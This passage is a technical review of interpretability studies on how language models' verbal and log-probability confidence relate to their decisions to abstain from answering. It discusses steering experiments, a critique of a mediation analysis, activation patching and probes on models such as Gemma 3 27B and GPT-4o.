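Researchers have applied nearly all of these methods to one decision: whether a model answers a question or abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Each question had four possible answers, and the experiment had four phases:

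1. The model had to pick one of the four answers. The probability it gave that answer is its log-probability confidence. In a separate call, it saw its answer again and chose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which is its verbal confidence.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
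3. The researchers steered Gemma while it did the phase 2 task.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the logits by a constant to make average confidence match accuracy. They chose the constant using another 1,000 questions.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions in phase 2. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1 percent, up from 63.7 percent when it had to answer everything. Each extra 10 points of log-probability confidence in phase 1 lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. The fitted curve reaches 50 percent abstention at a confidence of about 77 percent, which the researchers call the model's implicit threshold. The threshold was 74 percent in DeepSeek, 68 percent in Qwen and 38 percent in Gemma. GPT-4o's figure seems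 to depend on the other variables in the regression. The published coefficients for confidence alone would put its threshold at about 56 percent.

Any curve that falls from frequent to rare abstention has such a crossing point, so finding one doesn't show that the model compares its confidence with a threshold. Phase 4 is a better test, and abstention rose with the instructed threshold. But GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely. When its confidence was 80 percent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent. Gemma hardly responded to the instructed threshold until the researchers wrote 20 new versions of the prompt and used the most effective one.

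### What verbal confidence adds

The researchers then tested whether verbal confidence helps predict abstention in phase 2. The table gives the fit of several logistic regressions as pseudo-R², where 0 means the regression predicts no better than the overall abstention rate alone. The controls are the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easily relevant text can be found on Wikipedia.

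| Model | Controls only | With log-probability confidence | With verbal confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

In all four models, each measure improved the prediction when the other was already in the regression. The same was true in phase 4, though verbal confidence added only 0.002 in DeepSeek.

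This doesn't necessarily mean that models have two kinds of confidence. If a single internal state drove abstention and both measures captured it with separate errors, each would still add information to the other, because combining two noisy measurements reduces the error.

However, Gemma's verbal confidence predicted abstention better than log-probability confidence did, even though it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.53, compared with 0.63). If the measures differed only in noise, the noisier one should have been worse at predicting both. Verbal confidence seems to contain something that matters for abstention and has little to do with being right.

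Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer in phase 1, when abstaining wasn't an option, predicted phase 2 abstention well beyond what both measures could explain (AUC 0.77 for the remaining signal). Difficulty, topic and the spread of probability over the four answers didn't account for this, and the researchers don't know what the extra information is.

### Steering Gemma and dividing up the effect

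Kumaran, Daw and colleagues built a steering vector from phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They ranked these questions by the margin between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The vector is the average activation for 25 questions with large margins minus the average for 25 with small ones. They added it at the last token of the prompt on 500 new questions, at strengths from −2 to +2.

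Gemma abstained on about 28 percent of these questions without steering. It abstained on 66.5 percent when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0 percent when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis with two mediators. X is the steering strength, B is the probability of the best real answer, and A is the probability of the abstain option.

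- M₁, the confidence shift, is the change in B minus the change in A, compared with the same question without steering.
- M₂, the policy shift, comes from two fitted curves that predict abstention from B, one for steered runs and one for unsteered runs. It is the difference between the two predictions at the value of B in that run.

They estimated four equations:

- M₁ = *a*₁X + error
- M₂ = *a*₂X + error
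- log-odds of abstaining = *c′*X + *b*₁M₁ + *b*₂M₂
- log-odds of abstaining = *c*X

The total effect *c* is −0.82, so the log-odds fall by about 3.3 from −2 to +2, which matches the drop from 66.5 to 7.0 percent.

| Path | Coefficients | Effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the confidence shift | 0.11 and −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.0038 and 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
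| Direct | | −0.32 | 39% (not in the paper) |
| Sum of the three | | −1.09 | about 132% |
| Total effect, estimated separately | | −0.82 | 100% |

The paper concludes that steering works mainly by shifting confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and that the two indirect paths account for 93.3 percent of the effect.

The direct effect would then have to be about 7 percent, but it is 39 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the parts don't add up, which they attribute to the logistic regression, and say the relative contributions can still be interpreted. But the confidence shift contributes 67 percent of the total effect and only 50 percent of the sum of the parts. As in the earlier example of logistic regression, adding strong predictors makes the other coefficients larger. The numerator of the 67.1 percent therefore comes from a regression with a larger scale than the denominator,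 which probably inflates the share.

### A mediator that contains the outcome

The published equations show another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss: both mediators come from token probabilities rather than verbal reports. The 67.1 percent therefore can't support any claim about what the model said about its own confidence.

The researchers set the steering strength but only observed the mediators, so they must assume the second part of sequential ignorability. The only confounding assumption they state is about steering and abstention, and their design already rules out confounding between those two. Controlling for question difficulty changed the share only slightly, to 71.0 percent, but difficulty is only one possible confounder.

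The most serious problem is that M₁ nearly determines the outcome. Gemma always picked its most probable option, so it abstained when A was larger than B. Without steering, B averaged 0.37 and A averaged 0.25. On a question with exactly those values, the gap is 0.12, so Gemma abstains if M₁ is below −0.12 and answers if it is above. M₁ is therefore B − A, minus a constant for each question.

The coefficient *b*₁ then mostly reflects how much the unsteered gap varies between questions. If that gap were 0.12 for every question, M₁ would predict abstention perfectly and *b*₁ would be infinite.

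Suppose the steering vector only changed the probability of the token "5", the abstain option, and had nothing to do with confidence. When "5" became more likely, A would rise, B would fall, M₁ would become negative, and Gemma would abstain more. The analysis would again attribute much of the effect to confidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues recognise a similar problem in phase 4, where GPT-4o's probabilities for the real answers already reflected the instructed threshold and correlated with abstention at −0.91. They call this confidence "post-decisional" and use the phase 1 values to explain behaviour instead. But the same objection applies to the phase 3 mediators, which they calculated from runs in which the model could abstain.

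The policy shift also depends on the outcome, because the researchers fitted its curves to Gemma's abstentions. If steering raises A and leaves B unchanged, M₁ counts the change as a shift in confidence. Abstention also becomes more common at that value of B, so M₂ can count the same change as a shift in policy.

The estimates for this path are hard to believe too. With *a*₂ at −0.0038, the full range of steering changes the predicted abstention rate by about 1.5 percentage points, out of a total change of 59.5 points. The path accounts for 26.2 percent of the effect only because *b*₂ is 56.6, which means that one extra percentage point of predicted abstention multiplies the odds of abstaining by 1.76. Near the unsteered rate of 28 percent, one percentage point should multiply the odds by only about 1.05.

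The steering result doesn't depend on any of this. When the researchers changed the activations, abstention changed a lot. Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects, which general damage to the network wouldn't produce. The researchers built the vector only from correct answers, with the four answer positions roughly balanced, so it can't simply represent being right or a preference for one number.

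The vector could represent a tendency to choose the abstain option as much as doubt about the other four, because the margin used to rank the questions included the probability of abstaining. That probability averaged 0.12 in the high-margin group and 0.27 in the low-margin group. Steering shows that a state which separates clear answers from near-abstentions controls whether Gemma abstains.

That state also seems only loosely related to accuracy. Gemma answered 33.5 percent of the questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 93 percent under the strongest push toward high confidence, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent.

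### Where the stated confidence comes from

The mediation analysis did not include verbal confidence, but Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced it through the same model, Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own answer, then asked it to choose one of the ten confidence phrases. The model gave its rating after the colon that ended the prompt.

The assessment that Gemma forms right after answering, as described earlier, seems to be stored at the line break after the answer. In one experiment, they replaced the answer's input vectors with averages from other questions, so that the model couldn't tell what it had answered. Its stated confidence dropped to the lowest level. They then restored the original activation at one token and in one layer at a time:

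- Restoring the line break recovered part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25.
- Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30.
- Restoring the token after the line break recovered almost nothing.

The strong recovery at the final colon is unsurprising so close to the output, but the order is informative. The information is available at the line break several layers before it reaches the colon.

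A swap experiment gives a better idea of what the line break stores. The researchers copied its activation from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The model's confidence rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt hadn't changed. Copying from another high-confidence question had a smaller effect, so inserting material from a different question doesn't fully explain the drop.

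They also blocked the final colon from attending to particular tokens. In a short version of the prompt, blocking the line break changed the stated number in about 21 percent of cases. Blocking the question and answer changed it in about 10 percent, no more than blocking a control token did. The model therefore doesn't seem to reassess the answer when it states its confidence.

In the original, longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference. The researchers suspect that the information can also travel through the many instruction tokens in between. This null result and the partial recovery from patching suggest that the line break isn't the only route.

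The stored assessment reflects more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent.

Steering, patching or disrupting the token just *before* the answer had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered the same kind of position to control abstention. They found that a probe at that position could predict verbal confidence (R² of 0.39), and they describe verbal confidence as a readout of the state there. The two studies used different questions and vectors, but the interventions don't support the idea that this state causes the stated confidence. This may be another case where a probe can find information that the network doesn't use for the output in question.

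In phase 2, Gemma abstained at the token where it would otherwise have given its answer, before the later assessment could have any influence. An experiment can test whether that assessment influences a decision only if the model makes the decision after answering.

### Deciding whether to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studied a decision of this kind. The models answered a question and rated their confidence in a separate call. In another call, they saw the question and their answer again and chose whether to send the answer to a user or abstain. The prompt for that choice didn't include the rating, so the reported rating couldn't have caused the choice. Four models answered without written reasoning and four with it, and Qwen 3 235B was in both groups.

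For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUC for predicting whether the model would abstain and another for predicting whether its answer was correct. The *decision–truth gap* is the first AUC minus the second. On average, verbal confidence predicted abstention better than correctness, with a mean gap of +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. For log-probability confidence, the gap was close to zero.

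As Kumaran points out, a genuine estimate of correctness could also produce a gap. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80 percent confident in half its answers and 60 percent confident in the other half. If it abstains whenever its confidence is 60 percent, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But its confidence predicts correctness with an AUC of only 0.62, a gap of 0.38, because many of the 60 percent answers are right and some of the 80 percent answers are wrong.

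Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probability confidence could predict. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In some cases, a higher remainder went with more wrong answers. Kumaran concludes that part of verbal confidence is unrelated to correctness and reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

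These figures would also fit if verbal confidence were the model's estimate of whether it is right, but a poor one. For example, the model might be too sure of answers that sound familiar. If it abstains when this estimate is low, the errors affect both the report and the decision. Controlling for log-probability confidence would remove much of the accurate part of the estimate and leave the errors, which would predict abstention but not correctness.

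The effect could be large. Suppose the accurate part and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and the model abstains on the half of its answers with the lowest estimates. If log-probability confidence captures the accurate part exactly, the remainder has an AUC of 0.83 for abstention and 0.5 for correctness. Kumaran argues that the remainder would predict neither if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. That would be true if the noise affected only the report, but in Kumaran's description of this possibility, the model abstains when its confidence, including the noise, falls below a threshold, so the noise also affects abstention.

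The results for models with written reasoning are harder to interpret. Verbal confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, but log-probability confidence was available in only 7 of them. Log-probability confidence is also a weaker measure of how likely the answer is to be right in these models, because the answer's token probability is often close to 1 after a long piece of reasoning.

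### Probing and steering the state after the answer

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B at the token right after its answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining. On held-out questions, they predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer options, the AUC for abstention was only 0.68. Most of what determines the decision therefore seems to be present once the model has answered.

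The decision should be easier to predict than correctness, because under greedy decoding it depends only on the network and the prompt. Whether the answer is correct also depends on facts the network may never have learned. An AUC of 0.66 for correctness is compatible with a state that represents the model's best but unreliable guess about whether it is right.

For the steering experiment, Kumaran built two vectors from activations after the answer, one contrasting high and low verbal confidence and the other contrasting high and low log-probability confidence. The vectors overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in the most relevant layers, so Kumaran removed from each vector its component along the other and added what was left at the last token of the abstention prompt.

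Pushing Gemma 4 towards low verbal confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high verbal confidence had less effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway. The log-probability vector also changed how often it abstained. In Gemma 3 27B, the verbal-confidence and log-probability vectors were too similar to separate (about 0.80).

Both vectors came from runs with no abstain option, which avoids one weakness of the earlier steering study. A direction based on differences in what the model reports can therefore change what the model later decides, even without the part that the direction shares with log-probability confidence. Kumaran claims only that the report and the decision reflect a shared internal state, not that the report causes the decision.

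These experiments don't yet show that the same state produces both the confidence report and the decision whether to abstain. The steering experiment measured only the decision, and it changed the activations at the end of the abstention prompt instead of right after the answer. The evidence that the state after the answer produces the report comes from Gemma 3 27B and two smaller models. A more direct test would change the activation right after the answer in one model, then measure the confidence rating and the decision in separate runs.

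### Accuracy and stated confidence in different directions

Stated confidence could also be a poor guide to correctness because the model has better information that it doesn't use. Miao and Ungar (2026) make this argument in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, which studies three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To measure how likely a model was to get a question right, they had it answer 50 times and counted the correct answers. They trained one probe to predict this accuracy from a prompt that asked only for an answer, and another to predict the stated confidence from a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating.

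In Qwen2.5-7B, both probes worked on new questions, with R² up to 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence. But the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it expresses.

A cosine close to zero is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The activations came from different prompts, and an activation vector has thousands of numbers. A probe's weights also contain a lot of estimation noise, so two probes can point in nearly perpendicular directions even when the quantities they predict are related. This also applies to the two probes in Gemma 4, whose cosine similarity was −0.01.

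When Miao and Ungar used differences between average activations instead, the similarity reached 0.26, far higher than two random directions would normally have. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The relation between stated confidence and accuracy therefore depends on how the researcher asks for the rating, and a rating given alongside an answer may be especially misleading.

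Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on general-knowledge questions from 18.9 percent at the lowest setting to 88.3 percent at the highest. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer each rating, which improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes on hidden states did better than verbal confidence in three subject areas. In both studies, the network contained information about accuracy that its reports left out. Miao and Ungar didn't give the models a decision to make, so we don't know whether abstention would follow the accuracy direction or the stated-confidence direction.

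### Is it an estimate of being right?

The evidence from these methods fits a readout, where the report reflects a state that also affects the decision, better than a common input, where the same input affects each separately. Verbal confidence predicts abstention when the two come from separate calls. The report draws on a state that forms right after the answer, and steering along a direction taken from that position changes whether the model later abstains. But in the risk-taking experiments, no direction reliably changed both the self-report and the behaviour once the researchers removed surface cues.

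Researchers disagree about what the state represents. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, while Kumaran describes it as readiness to commit. Miao and Ungar describe stated confidence as largely independent of the model's own information about its accuracy.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions. On trivia, Gemma 3 27B's verbal confidence separated right from wrong answers almost as well as token probabilities did, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. On the multiple-choice questions in the abstention study, the AUCs were 0.53 for verbal confidence and 0.63 for token probabilities. The same state could estimate correctness fairly well on one set of questions and poorly on another.

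Changing the penalty for a wrong answer could help settle this. The penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right, but it should affect how ready a model is to commit to it. A researcher could mention a heavy penalty before the model answers, then check whether the state after the answer and the confidence rating both change. Kumaran compared a cautious prompt with a neutral one, but only in the call where the model decided whether to abstain, so the wording couldn't have affected the confidence rating.
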